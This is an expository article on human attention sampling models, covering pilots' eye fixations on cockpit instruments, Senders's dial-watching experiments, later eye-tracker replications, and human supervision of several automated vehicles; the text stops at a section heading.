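# Attention sampling models, from cockpit instruments to the supervision of many vehicles

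## Why a supervisor of many sources has to sample

Attention sampling models describe quantitatively how a person watching several sources of information divides looks among them. They predict how often the person will look at each source, how long each look will last, and how much is likely to happen at one source while the person is looking at another. Researchers began building these models in the 1950s for aircraft instrument panels and later applied them to radar screens, drones and groups of robots.

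A supervisor of many sources has to sample because only the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina, resolves fine detail, and it takes in an area about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. Outside that area a person may notice movement or a flash, but generally cannot read a pointer against a scale. Someone responsible for a dozen dials therefore has to look at them in turn, and between looks knows each dial's state only from memory and expectation. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, call this overt sampling, because an onlooker can see the eyes move. They contrast it with covert sampling, in which a person switches attention with no outward sign, either between two sources in the same place or between something seen and something heard.

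### The single-channel assumption

To the limits of the eye the early models add an assumption about the mind: attention works as a single channel that serves one demand at a time. ("Channel" here means the observer's own capacity. In everything that follows it means a source that the observer watches.)

The idea that people attend to sources one at a time is older than the models. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century timed a star's passage across a reference line by watching the star while listening to a ticking clock, and different observers made different constant errors. In 1822 the astronomer Friedrich Bessel suggested that an observer cannot compare a sight with a sound in the same instant, and that people differ in how long they take to switch between them. Later laboratory work suggested a similar limit. Telford found that when two signals followed each other too closely, the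 response to the second came as much as 150 milliseconds late. Welford attributed the delay to the nervous system's inability to organise two responses at the same time.

The psychologist Donald Hebb thought that his colleagues had exaggerated the unity of attention. He pointed out that people argue while driving a car, although neither activity seems possible without attention. Senders and colleagues replied that observers easily mistake rapid alternation for simultaneity. That reply is difficult to test from outside, since fast enough switching looks the same as true sharing, and they conceded that the question was still open for covert sampling. A model of where people look among widely spaced instruments depends much less on the answer, because it needs only the weaker claim that a person reads one dial at a time.

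The assumption implies that an observer with one source and no distractions would detect nearly everything of interest on it. With two or more unrelated sources, the observer will sometimes be busy with one when another needs attention, and may miss something important if the delay is too long. On this account, people miss things because they cannot watch every source at once, even when every source is legible and they are fully alert.

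### Basic terms

A cook with several pans on the stove faces a small version of the problem. Each pan is a *channel*, a source of information that somebody must watch. A *look* is a glance into a pan, and the *look duration* is the time it takes, including the movement of the eyes to the pan. The *revisit interval* is the time between successive looks at the same pan. An *event* is a change that the cook is supposed to notice, such as milk coming to the boil. A *missed event* is one that ends, or does its harm, before anyone notices it, as when the milk boils over before the cook looks again.

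Channels also differ in how fast they change. Milk over a high flame, for example, needs closer watching than a stew. *Bandwidth* measures this speed as the highest frequency, in cycles per second, at which a signal varies appreciably.

In a cockpit, the airspeed indicator is one channel. If its pointer never swings up and down faster than once every five seconds, its bandwidth is 0.2 cycles per second. A pilot who looks at it 18 times a minute has an average revisit interval of a little over three seconds. An event might be the airspeed falling below the safe minimum for landing. If the pointer dips below that limit and recovers between two looks, the pilot misses the event, and the dial shows no trace of it at the next look.

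### What pilots looked at

The first large body of data on such looks came from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, where the psychologist Paul Fitts and several Air Force officers filmed the eyes of pilots in flight. *Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) lists nine reports from this work, published between 1949 and 1954, the first five of which Fitts co-wrote.

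The third report in the series *Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots* (Fitts, Jones and Milton, 1949) covers landings by ground-controlled approach, in which a controller follows the aircraft on radar and talks the pilot down. Forty Air Force pilots, with 700 to 5,000 hours of flying time, each made two approaches. A hood limited their view to the instrument panel, and a safety pilot rode along. A camera photographed the pilot's face in a mirror on the panel at eight frames a second, for thirty seconds starting about four and a half miles before touchdown and for another thirty seconds starting a mile and a half before it. Assistants then compared each frame with reference shots of the same pilot looking directly at each instrument.

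The averages are below. The last column is simple arithmetic: sixty seconds divided by the number of looks per minute.

| Instrument | Looks per minute | Look duration (seconds) | Average revisit interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional gyro (heading) | 33.3 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Gyro horizon (attitude) | 20.6 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| Airspeed indicator | 18.2 | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| Vertical speed indicator | 6.2 | 0.47 | 10 |
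| Altimeter | 4.7 | 0.39 | 13 |
| Turn and bank indicator | 3.2 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Engine instruments | 2.6 | 0.88 | 23 |

The typical pilot made 93 looks a minute, averaging 0.67 seconds each, which was enough to fill the minute. Any extra look at one instrument therefore took time from the others. Three instruments took 85 percent of the viewing time, and the directional gyro alone took about half. Flying experience had no significant relation to how often or how long the pilots looked.

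Thirty-eight of the forty pilots had also flown approaches with a radio landing system, which gave them one more instrument to read. Without it, they used the time this freed to look at each remaining instrument one to five more times per minute. They also spent longer on each look, particularly at the directional gyro and the airspeed indicator.

The Wright-Patterson group took the frequency of looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance, and the duration of looks as a sign of how hard it was to read. They proposed laying out the panel so that the most frequent eye movements between instruments, called transitions, would be short. In the 1949 data, 59 percent of all transitions were between the directional gyro and either the gyro horizon or the airspeed indicator, in either direction. Movements to the left and to the right were about equally common, so Fitts and colleagues concluded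 that pilots had little tendency to check instruments in a fixed order. According to *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018), designers later used the results to put the most watched instruments in the middle of the standard panel.

The interpretation of duration has the best support of the three within the series. Looks at the directional gyro grew longer as the aircraft neared the runway, where a pilot presumably tries to hold the heading more exactly and so has to read the dial more precisely. Looks also tended to be longer at night, when the panel was dim. But duration depends on the pilot's habits too. Pilots who looked at the directional gyro more often took shorter looks at it (correlation −0.64).

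How often pilots looked at an instrument is weaker evidence of its importance. The psychologist Neville Moray later suggested that pilots may have looked most often at certain instruments because their pointers moved fastest. An important instrument needs few looks if its pointer moves slowly. Eisma and colleagues note that the original films cannot settle the matter, because the Fitts group did not record the instrument readings. Senders, Carbonell and Ward wanted to test a theory of sampling with the Wright-Patterson data, but without those readings they had to turn to new experiments.

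Position on the panel matters too. Milton, McIntosh and Cole (1952), in *Fixations During Day and Night GCA Approaches Using an Experimental Instrument Panel*, filmed fifteen instructor pilots with the instruments rearranged. In daytime, the pilots looked at the vertical speed indicator, now next to the directional gyro, 22.7 times a minute, against 6.2 on the standard panel. Training may explain part of the rise, since the Air Force's instrument school had begun to emphasize the instrument more between the two studies. Pilots also looked about once a minute at the cross-pointer, even though it was switched off during these approaches. Training does not explain this as easily. They probably looked at it because it was directly in front of them, between two dials they used constantly.

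In the same study, eye movements between the directional gyro and the vertical speed indicator rose from 5 percent of the total to 29 percent on the new layout. Eye movements depend partly on the existing arrangement of instruments, so they are an uncertain guide to the best one. Fitts and his co-authors had given the same warning about their own figures in 1949.

### Reconstructing a signal and checking it

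How often a person should look at a dial depends on what the person wants to know. In the 1966 report, Senders and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are often both called "monitoring."

In *reconstruction*, the observer wants to know the signal's value at every moment, including between looks. How often the observer must look then depends only on the signal's bandwidth. The minimum is the Nyquist rate, which is twice the bandwidth, so a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.2 cycles per second needs a look at least every two and a half seconds. In their theory, greater precision requires longer looks but not more of them. The timing does not depend on what the last look showed, so the observer could plan the whole schedule in advance.

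In *check-reading*, the observer checks only whether a value is above, below or within the acceptable limits, and doesn't need the exact number. Senders and his co-authors think most people who watch instruments for a living are doing this. It calls for a different pattern of looks, because the width of the limits now matters. An occasional look is enough for a signal that rarely comes near its limits, however fast the pointer moves, but the same signal needs constant attention if the limits are tight.

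When to look again also depends on the last reading. Suppose an oil temperature gauge has a red zone at the top of its scale. If the pointer was in the middle at the last look, the observer can wait until the chance that it has entered the red zone exceeds what they will tolerate, or until the old reading is too old to help estimate the present one, whichever comes sooner. If the pointer was just short of the red zone, the observer should look again almost immediately. Using the last reading to decide when to look again is called *conditional sampling*. How large a chance the observer will tolerate depends on the burden of looking and the harm from letting the value stray outside its limits.

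Check-reading and signal reconstruction can be hard to tell apart in eye-movement data. If several dials have equally large swings and equally wide limits, a check-reader will look at them in proportion to their bandwidths, just as someone reconstructing the signals would. To separate the two strategies, an experimenter has to record the pointer's position at each look as well as the position of the eyes.

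A pilot who corrects every small deviation may need to look at the instruments more often, as Senders, Carbonell and Ward observe, even though such tight control keeps the pointers close to where they should be and would seem to make looking less urgent. The pilots whom Fitts filmed were flying the aircraft by hand, so their looks served both control and monitoring.

### From instruments to vehicles

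Automation separates controlling an aircraft from monitoring it. An autopilot that holds altitude measures the height, compares it with the height the pilot has set, moves the control surfaces and measures again. Engineers call this closing the control loop. The pilot no longer needs a fresh reading every few seconds to steer, but still has to check that the autopilot is working.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the standard account of this new role. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines *supervisory control* as an arrangement in which one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators. Its looser definition also covers computers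 that digest data for display and turn a person's general commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback to the supervisor. In both cases an intelligent machine stands between the person and the process, much as a knowledgeable member of staff would.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divides the supervisor's work into six parts: planning, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. Sampling models apply mainly to monitoring and discovering failures. Taking over a faulty machine may occupy a supervisor for minutes, so counting looks alone will understate the workload.

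Sheridan also pointed out that a single station could coordinate many automatic subsystems by sharing its time among them. When the subsystems are vehicles, the question of how to divide attention among dials applies on a larger scale. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, explain the change with three nested control loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next handles navigation, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as a camera. Checking the vehicle's health involves all three. The Wright-Patterson pilots, whose minutes were already full, suggest that a person flying by hand has no time for a second aircraft. One person can look after several vehicles only when automation takes over the two inner loops, and each vehicle then becomes a channel. The estimated number of vehicles one operator can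 handle is called *fan-out*.

Checking a vehicle, however, can take much longer than checking a dial. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced drone operators to supervise five simulated aircraft, each with its own form showing thirteen health readings. The operators could open only one form at a time and had to compare its numbers with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes on average, so checking all five would take about twenty-five. The researchers then displayed all the forms together and marked each reading as normal, doubtful or faulty. The time per aircraft fell to two minutes, and the operators detected most faults within about five seconds.

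## Senders's dial experiments: how often a moving signal must be looked at

The number of channels one person can watch depends on how often each needs a look and how long a look takes. The Wright-Patterson films gave averages of both for existing panels, but no way to predict them for a panel not yet built. In the early 1950s John Senders, who later led the 1966 study, proposed that an engineer could calculate both from the signal on each dial. His theory describes an ideal observer who looks at each dial at regular intervals. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, call it the periodic sampling model, one of three models he used to relate looks to signal bandwidth.

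### Calculating the load of a panel

Suppose a pointer swings to one side and back once every five seconds. Someone who looks every five seconds will find it in the same place each time and may conclude that it has stopped. An observer needs at least two looks per swing to follow the movement. Claude Shannon showed that if a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, readings taken every 1/(2W) seconds are enough to reconstruct all of it. The ideal observer therefore looks at the dial 2W times a second, which is the Nyquist rate. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second needs almost one look a second, while one with a bandwidth of 0.03 needs a look about every seventeen seconds.

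The length of a look depends on how precisely the observer has to read the dial. A is the signal's amplitude, or the pointer's typical distance from its average position, and E is the error that the task permits. Both are root-mean-square values, meaning the square root of the average squared distance. The ratio A/E is roughly the number of pointer positions the observer must tell apart. Information theory measures such distinctions in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. By Shannon's formula, a signal of this kind produces 2W log₂(A/E) bits per second. At 2W looks per second, that is log₂(A/E) bits per look, or two bits for a ratio of 4 and three for a ratio of 8.

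Laboratory studies by Hick and Hyman had found that people respond more slowly the more information a stimulus carries, and that under some conditions the increase follows a straight line. Senders assumed that the same holds for reading a dial. One look then takes

D = K log₂(A/E) + C

seconds. K is the time a person needs to take in one bit. C is a fixed cost per look, which covers the movement of the eyes and the shortest time for which they can rest on a dial.

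Multiplying the number of looks per second by their duration gives the share of the observer's time that one dial takes up:

T = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

The load of the panel is the sum of T over all its dials, each with its own W, A and E. At a load of 1, reading the dials takes all of the observer's time.

Senders and colleagues considered 0.2 seconds per bit a reasonable value for K and 0.1 seconds a reasonable value for C. With these values, an observer must look at a dial with a bandwidth of 0.2 cycles per second and an A/E ratio of 4 for 0.5 seconds at a time, 0.4 times per second, which takes 20 percent of the observer's time. Halving the permitted error adds one bit per look and raises the share to 28 percent. Doubling the bandwidth instead raises it to 40 percent. In this model, doubling the bandwidth therefore usually takes up more of the observer's time than halving the permitted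 error.

The sum is a minimum. If an observer looks more often than 2W times a second, each reading resembles the one before. Each look then yields less information and takes less time, so the part of the load that depends on K stays the same. But every extra look adds the fixed time C.

Senders meant the equation as a design tool. An engineer who wants to add an instrument estimates its T, adds it to the load of the existing panel and checks that the total stays below 1. For identical channels, the maximum number is 1/(2WD). If every dial has a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz and each look takes 0.4 seconds, a dial uses 8 percent of the observer's time and one person can watch twelve. A total below 1 does not guarantee that every dial is read on time, because two may need to be read at the same moment. Later models treat this as a queueing problem.

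Senders and colleagues planned their experiments using measured look durations instead of K and C. In all the studies Senders knew of, looks at aircraft-type instruments averaged about 0.40 seconds, including eye movement. At that rate, a person can make 2.5 looks per second. Since each cycle per second of bandwidth requires two looks per second, dials whose bandwidths sum to 1.25 cycles per second take up all of the observer's time.

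They called the estimate crude, and it is sensitive to how long each look lasts. Pilots in the 1949 landing study averaged 0.67 seconds per look, which would put the limit at about 0.75 cycles per second, 40 percent below the estimate.

### Looks that a camera cannot count

An observer may read the same dial twice in a row, which appears on film as a single long look. To compare theory with film, Senders needed to know how often this happens, so he assumed that the observer chooses each next dial at random, with probability proportional to how often that dial needs a look. The choice includes the dial just read.

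If P is a dial's share of all looks, a proportion P of its looks directly follow another look at the same dial. Film shows such successive looks as one, so it records only 1 − P of the true number, and the visible looks are longer by a factor of 1/(1 − P). On a panel with a total bandwidth of 1.20, a fast dial with a bandwidth of 0.48 has a share of 0.4. The model requires 0.96 looks per second at it, but a camera would show only about 0.58. For a slow dial with a bandwidth of 0.03, the loss is under 3 percent.

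The same assumption predicts how often the eyes will move between any two dials. If P is a dial's share of looks, the expected share of all visible movements that are between dials *a* and *b* is 2PₐP_b, divided by one minus the sum of the squares of all the dials' shares. The eyes will move often between two dials that are each looked at often, even if the observer sees no connection between their readings.

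When Senders and colleagues applied the formula to the Wright-Patterson data, its predictions did not match the films exactly, but the researchers judged them close enough to have led to the same decisions about panel layout. Pilots may therefore have looked back and forth between the directional gyro and the gyro horizon so often largely because they looked at each one often.

### Four dials, then six

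Senders first tested the theory in 1954. According to Eisma and colleagues, five undergraduates spent an hour a day for thirty days watching four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second, pressing a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Senders analyzed three minutes of film from each hour. The rate of looks rose almost linearly with bandwidth, W (correlation 0.98). The fitted line was 2.44W + 0.05 looks per second, somewhat steeper than the predicted 2W. Summed over the four dials, this gives more than three looks per second, above the estimated capacity of 2.5, so the fitted rates presumably include the correction for repeated looks.

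Ten years later NASA paid for a repeat with more dials and slower signals. Senders and colleagues had five students in their fourth year of high school each sit with their chin on a rest, 30 inches from six dials in two rows of three. The dials were six inches apart, and their pointers ranged from −50 to +50. The signals' bandwidths ranged from 0.03 cycles per second on the slowest dial to 0.48 on the fastest, with 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.32 in between. The researchers chose the total, 1.20, to load the students almost fully. Each signal was a sum of many sine waves, so the pointer seemed to wander at random.

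The students pressed a silent switch whenever any pointer went beyond 40 in either direction. The researchers promised bonuses for reporting the right number of crossings, but paid random amounts between 50 cents and $1.50 and did not tell the students how well they were doing. After ten one-hour practice sessions, a camera filmed each student's eyes at twelve frames per second for about eleven minutes.

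In one of the five recordings the camera ran at the wrong speed, and in another the fastest dial was not working. The other three gave about 33 minutes of film and 4,000 looks. The averages are below.

| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Predicted looks per second (2W) | Looks per second on film | Looks per second after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
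| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The students looked most often at the fastest dial and least often at the slowest, in the predicted order. But they looked too seldom at the two fastest dials and far too often at the slow ones. They needed to look at the slowest dial only once every seventeen seconds, but looked at it about every five. The line fitted to the corrected figures is 1.34W + 0.17, whereas the predicted line is 2W.

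Even the slope of 1.34 relies heavily on the correction. Eisma and colleagues give an uncorrected slope of 0.61 for all the six-dial experiments of the 1960s combined. The students' visible looks averaged 0.49 seconds on the fastest dial and 0.42 on the slowest. If they had often read the fastest dial twice in a row, their visible looks at it should have been about two thirds longer than their looks at slow dials. Senders and his co-authors thought the fast signals were predictable enough to read quickly. The students may instead have seldom looked twice in succession, in which case the correction inflates the figures for fast dials and the true slope is lower than 1.34.

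Taken literally, the constant of 0.17 means that a dial that hardly moves still gets a look every six seconds. At 0.4 seconds per look, about fifteen such dials would fill the observer's time, whereas the model would allow almost any number of them. People with fifteen dials might well look at each less often, which cannot be determined from a line fitted to six dials. Still, the result suggests that slow channels take much more of the observer's time than the Nyquist rate implies.

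### Why the students watched slow dials too closely

Senders and colleagues offered several explanations, including forgetting. The model includes only the uncertainty that builds up because the pointer moves, but the observer's memory of the last reading also fades, especially during the long gaps between looks at a slow dial. The students' time was nearly full, so those who went back early to the slow dials had less left for the fast ones. This would help to explain why the 1954 results came closer to the theory, since the slowest dial in that study needed a look about every six seconds.

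Another explanation is that observers can see a pointer's speed as well as its position. In theory, someone who reads both needs to look only half as often, W times per second instead of 2W. Movement is easier to see on a fast dial, so the reduction would be greatest there. But Eisma and colleagues point out that this cannot explain the difference between the two studies, because the undergraduates of 1954 could also see the pointers move.

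The signals may also have been at fault. The researchers thought they looked more like a swinging pendulum than random movement, and a pendulum's position is easier to guess between looks. So the researchers repeated the experiment with signals from an electronic noise generator. The new bandwidths were 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64, which sum to 1.26, only slightly more than before. Four of the students practised for five hours, and the report gives results for two of them.

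The students called the new signals "much harder" and said an hour of them was more tiring. They spent only about half a percent of the time looking away from the dials, compared with about 5 percent in the other experiments. The rate of looks rose more steeply with bandwidth, and a line fitted to the corrected averages has a slope of about 1.5. Visible looks at the fastest dial now lasted 0.68 seconds, compared with roughly 0.4 on the others, as the model predicts if observers often read a fast dial twice in a row.

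This gives some support to the idea that the old signals were too predictable, but the comparison is weak because there were only two students, both already had weeks of experience, and the fastest dial was faster than any in the first six-dial experiment. Even with the better signals, the students still looked at slow dials more often than predicted. They looked at the slowest about 0.18 times per second, more than four times the predicted rate. Forgetting might explain this.

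### The dial that stopped

The first student the researchers filmed had only five working dials. The fastest signal, at 0.48 cycles per second, was missing throughout the recording, and the researchers discovered this only at the end. Her classmates looked at that dial about 30 times a minute when it worked. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, then 12, 9, 5, 6, 2, 3, 1 and 1 times in the following minutes, and not at all in the tenth.

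The researchers compared this decline to extinction, in which a learned response gradually disappears once it no longer brings a reward. The student had learned over ten hours of practice that this dial moved more than any other, and she took about ten minutes to unlearn it. Her looks evidently depended on what she expected the dial to do as well as on what it was doing. Results from one student cannot show how fast other people would adjust, and the researchers themselves asked whether her behaviour was typical. But the pattern is worrying for supervisors of automatic equipment, because if a sensor fails in a way that leaves its reading steady, the supervisor may soon stop checking it.

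The accident also showed that an observer with spare time can look at the dials more often than the model requires. The five working dials had a total bandwidth of 0.72, so the model required 1.44 looks per second. She made 2.2, and looked at each dial more often than her classmates did. Eye movements are therefore a poor measure of how much time a task needs unless the observer is busy, because people with time to spare may look around almost as much as people without it.

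### Practice improves detection after looking has settled

Over the thirty hours of the 1954 study, Senders could follow the effects of practice. At first the undergraduates looked too often at slow dials and too seldom at fast ones. Their looking rates became stable and close to the theory's predictions after two or three hours, and the remaining bias disappeared within about five hours. They kept getting better at detecting threshold crossings for about twenty hours.

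For some fifteen hours, the undergraduates distributed their looks about as the model prescribes but still missed crossings they would later learn to catch. Perhaps they were learning to read the dials faster, or to time their looks better within the same average rate. Whatever the reason, average rates of looking do not determine how many events a person will miss. In 1964 Senders and colleagues stopped the training at ten hours because they wanted to measure looks, not detection.

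### Precision, simpler displays and related signals

None of the experiments described so far could test the load equation's precision term, K log₂(A/E). All the dials had similar amplitudes and the same limits, so the model predicted looks of equal length. Senders and colleagues had planned to have the students read the values aloud, with different degrees of precision for different dials, but speech is too slow to keep up with the eyes. Instead they covered two of the four dials with coarse scales, marked only at 0, 25 and 50, so that the students would have to estimate where 40 lay.

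The students said that the coarse scales took longer to read, but the film showed no difference in the length of looks, and somewhat fewer looks at the coarse dials. The researchers considered the experiment a failure. The ordinary scales, with a mark every two units, may have been just as hard to read, and the students may have been tired of the task after two months of watching dials almost daily. The precision term is therefore based on an analogy with reaction times, and it is safer for an engineer to use a measured look duration in the equation.

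In another experiment, the dial with a bandwidth of 0.12 showed only whether its signal was beyond the limit. The students looked at it slightly less often on average, 0.22 times a second against 0.28 for the ordinary dial. Three of the five looked much less often, but one looked much more often. Their looks were no shorter. The researchers concluded that a designer could treat an on-off display like an ordinary dial when calculating load. They added that a display able to catch the eye from the edge of vision, roughly as an alert does, would probably need fewer looks.

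The equation also adds up the dials as if they were unrelated. To test this, the researchers replaced the 0.12-bandwidth signal with a mixture that had a correlation of 0.9 with the 0.20-bandwidth signal. An observer who knew this could have inferred much of one reading from the other. Yet the students spent only about 7 percent less time on the pair than the researchers estimated for two unrelated signals, and only one of the five noticed the relation. The dials stood for nothing, so the students had little to help them find the relation. Senders and his colleagues expected pilots to do better, because a pilot knows why a change in one instrument should bring a change in another.

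### A different task from the one in the theory

Senders and colleagues raised the most serious objection to their own experiments. The theory is about reconstructing a signal, but their students were check-reading, since they only had to report when a pointer passed 40. With equal amplitudes and equal limits on every dial, the researchers wrote, it was a "logical necessity" that looks would be proportional to bandwidth. The near-perfect correlation between the two is good evidence that people adapt to how fast a signal moves, but it cannot show that they are trying to reconstruct it.

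Suppose two dials have the same bandwidth and the same limits, +40 and −40, and the readings on both follow a bell curve centred on zero. The first dial's readings have a standard deviation of 20, so the limits are two standard deviations from zero and the pointer is beyond them about 5 percent of the time. The second dial's readings have a standard deviation of 13, so the limits are about three standard deviations from zero and the pointer is beyond them about 0.2 percent of the time. The periodic sampling model requires equally frequent looks at both, although someone who only wants to catch crossings has much less reason to look at the second.

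The researchers had adjusted the six signals to roughly equal amplitudes, without thinking at the time that small differences would matter. If the fast signals were slightly too weak and the slow ones slightly too strong, the fast pointers would have crossed the limit less often than intended and the slow ones more often. A sensible check-reader would then have underwatched the fast dials and overwatched the slow ones, as the students did. By the end of the project, Senders and colleagues thought that the ratio of the limit to the signal's variability was the most important influence on how often people look. They still held that bandwidth matters most when that ratio is the same for every dial.

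They advised engineers to use the simple model with care on real panels, where instruments differ in their limits, in how they relate to one another and in how serious a missed event would be. They could not test conditional sampling, their proposal for check-reading, because the 1964 films showed the students' eyes but not the pointers.

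## The dial experiments repeated with modern eye trackers

In 2018 Eisma and colleagues repeated Senders's six-dial experiment, this time recording the pointers' positions as well as eye movements. They showed 86 students at Delft University of Technology videos of six dials on a computer screen, while an eye tracker recorded the right eye's gaze 2,000 times a second. The dials had the same bandwidths as in Senders's first six-dial experiment, from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line on its dial.

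The task differed slightly from Senders's. The Delft students practised for only 20 seconds, with a single dial, whereas his had practised for ten hours. The dashed line also marked the pointer's average position instead of a limit far from it, so a pointer somewhere on the panel crossed its line about once a second.

### Familiar looks and many missed crossings

The students nevertheless looked at the dials almost exactly as Senders's students had. The best-fitting line was 0.64W + 0.20 looks per second, where W is the bandwidth, compared with 0.61W + 0.18 for the uncorrected six-dial results of the 1960s. The surplus of looks at slow dials and the shortage at fast ones were therefore not peculiar to Senders's five high school students.

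The eye tracker also showed clearly, as the old films had not, that looks lasted longer on faster dials, rising from about 0.39 seconds on the slowest to 0.59 on the fastest. The measured difference was about 50 percent, and Senders's correction for repeated looks predicts about 60 percent. But the students may also have kept looking at a dial to see its pointer cross the line, which would lengthen looks in the same way.

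The students detected 47.5 percent of crossings in their first video and 51.2 percent in their last. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers counted any press within half a second before or after a crossing, and the spacebar did not show which dial the student had in mind. With a crossing every second or so, many random presses would also have counted.

Detection was worst on the slowest dial, at 31 percent. The students looked at it about every 4.6 seconds, far more often than the Nyquist rate requires. That rate is enough to reconstruct a signal afterwards, but reporting a crossing within half a second requires looking at nearly the right moment or predicting when it will come. Frequent looks at a slow channel may therefore be sensible for a supervisor who has to respond promptly.

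### Fast dials at the centre or the edge

Senders did not report how he had arranged his dials. Eisma and colleagues used a different arrangement in each of their seven videos and ranked the arrangements by how far the eyes would have to travel to catch every crossing. The arrangement requiring the least travel had the two fastest dials in the middle and the two slowest in corners, and the slope of the line relating looks to bandwidth was 1.00. The arrangement requiring the most travel had the two fastest dials in opposite corners and the two slowest in the middle, and the slope was 0.44.

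Moving the slowest dial from a corner to the middle nearly doubled the looks it received, from 0.13 to 0.25 per second. Moving the fastest dial away from the middle reduced its looks from 0.55 to 0.43 per second. The Air Force pilots had similarly kept glancing at a switched-off instrument in front of them. Detection changed less, from 52.9 percent in the easiest arrangement to 48.1 percent in the hardest.

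The slope did not fall steadily from the easiest arrangement to the hardest. It was 0.38 in the fifth and 0.66 in the sixth. The pointer movements also differed between videos, so the arrangement may not explain all of the difference. Still, an engineer who predicts looks from bandwidth alone could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Three models of when to look again

Senders's 1983 doctoral thesis contains three models of the observer, which Eisma and colleagues explained with computer simulations in 2020. The models differ most in their predictions of revisit intervals. The dial with a bandwidth of 0.12 is a convenient example because it accounts for exactly a tenth of the six dials' total bandwidth.

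In the *periodic sampling model*, the interval is always 1/(2W), or 4.2 seconds for this dial. Senders himself called the model unrealistic because an observer would often have to look at several dials with different periods at the same moment.

The *random constrained sampling model* uses the random choice of dials that Senders had assumed in correcting for repeated looks. If *p* is the dial's share of the total bandwidth, the probability that the observer first returns to it on the *k*-th look is

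(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p

If each look takes *D* seconds, the average revisit interval is *D*/*p*. With looks of 0.4 seconds and *p* = 0.1, the average is 4 seconds, close to the periodic value, but the standard deviation is 3.8 seconds. The most common interval is the shortest possible one, an immediate second look. About 12 percent of intervals exceed 8 seconds, so an observer with a reasonable average can still leave a dial unchecked long enough to miss a lot.

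In the *conditional sampling model*, the interval before the observer next looks at a dial depends on its last reading. Senders compared the observer to someone reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls about on the grass. The person looks up sooner if they last saw the infant near the edge or heading towards it, or if the infant is generally active.

The calculation starts from the last reading, Y, measured from the pointer's average position. After τ seconds the best guess of the pointer's position is ρY. Here ρ is the correlation between the signal at one moment and the same signal τ seconds later. For the signals in these experiments, if all frequencies up to W are equally strong,

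ρ = sin(2πWτ) / (2πWτ)

The correlation ρ is 1 immediately after the look and then falls, so the best guess drifts back towards the average and becomes less certain. Its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the whole signal. A bell curve centred on the best guess, with this standard deviation, gives the probability that the pointer is now beyond the limit. The observer looks again when this probability peaks in one version of the model, and as soon as it exceeds a tolerated level in another.

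Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 100 degrees, the limit is at +100 and the observer tolerates a 10 percent chance that the pointer is beyond it. If the last reading was 70, the observer should return to the 0.12 dial after about 0.6 seconds. If it was zero, the observer can wait about 2.1 seconds. On the slowest dial, both times are four times as long. Bandwidth still sets the scale of the intervals in this model, but the pointer's position determines which ones are short.

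### What drew the students' eyes

The random and conditional models both predict irregular intervals, so irregularity alone cannot distinguish them. But the intervals are unrelated to the pointer only in the random model, and the Delft recordings made it possible to test this directly.

In the 2018 data, the students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at pointers that were moving quickly, even on slow dials. When a slow dial's pointer happened to move at about 40 degrees per second, the students looked at it about as much as they looked at the fast dials. Neither the periodic nor the random model allows for such changes within a single dial. Students who more often looked at the right dial at the right moment detected more crossings (correlation 0.78).

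The students were thus conditional samplers, but perhaps not of the kind Senders described. His observer works from the last reading he remembers, and to calculate the next crossing he would need to consider which way the pointer was moving. The Delft students looked towards pointers that were moving fast at that moment, whether the pointers were approaching the line or leaving it. Eisma and colleagues concluded that the students noticed the movement in their peripheral vision and that it drew their eyes. This also explains how they managed with almost no practice. They divided their time unequally among the dials within the first fifteen seconds of a video, and the slope rose only from 0.61 to 0.68 over all seven videos.

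Senders had tried to exclude this possibility by spacing the dials widely and using thin pointers. But in 1955 he and two colleagues had found that people could almost perfectly distinguish pointer positions 45 degrees apart on a dial as much as 40 degrees from the line of sight. The fastest and slowest dials in his experiments may therefore have looked different even in peripheral vision.

Bakay (2022), in *Effect of gaze-contingent windows on visual sampling*, simulated the three models on the first minute of the same videos and compared them with the eye movements of 33 new students. The students spent about 25 percent of their time on the fastest dial, while the simulated observers spent 40 to 45 percent. The comparison is a poor test of conditional sampling because Bakay's conditional observer was in effect periodic. It returned to a dial when its best guess of the pointer's position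 reached the dashed line, which lay at the pointer's average position. By the formula above, that happens 1/(2W) seconds after the last reading, whatever that reading was.

A much simpler rule matched the students' behavior more closely. An observer who always looks at the dial whose pointer is nearest in time to its line would look at the fastest dial about 30 percent of the time. But following that rule requires seeing all six dials at once.

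### Hiding the other dials

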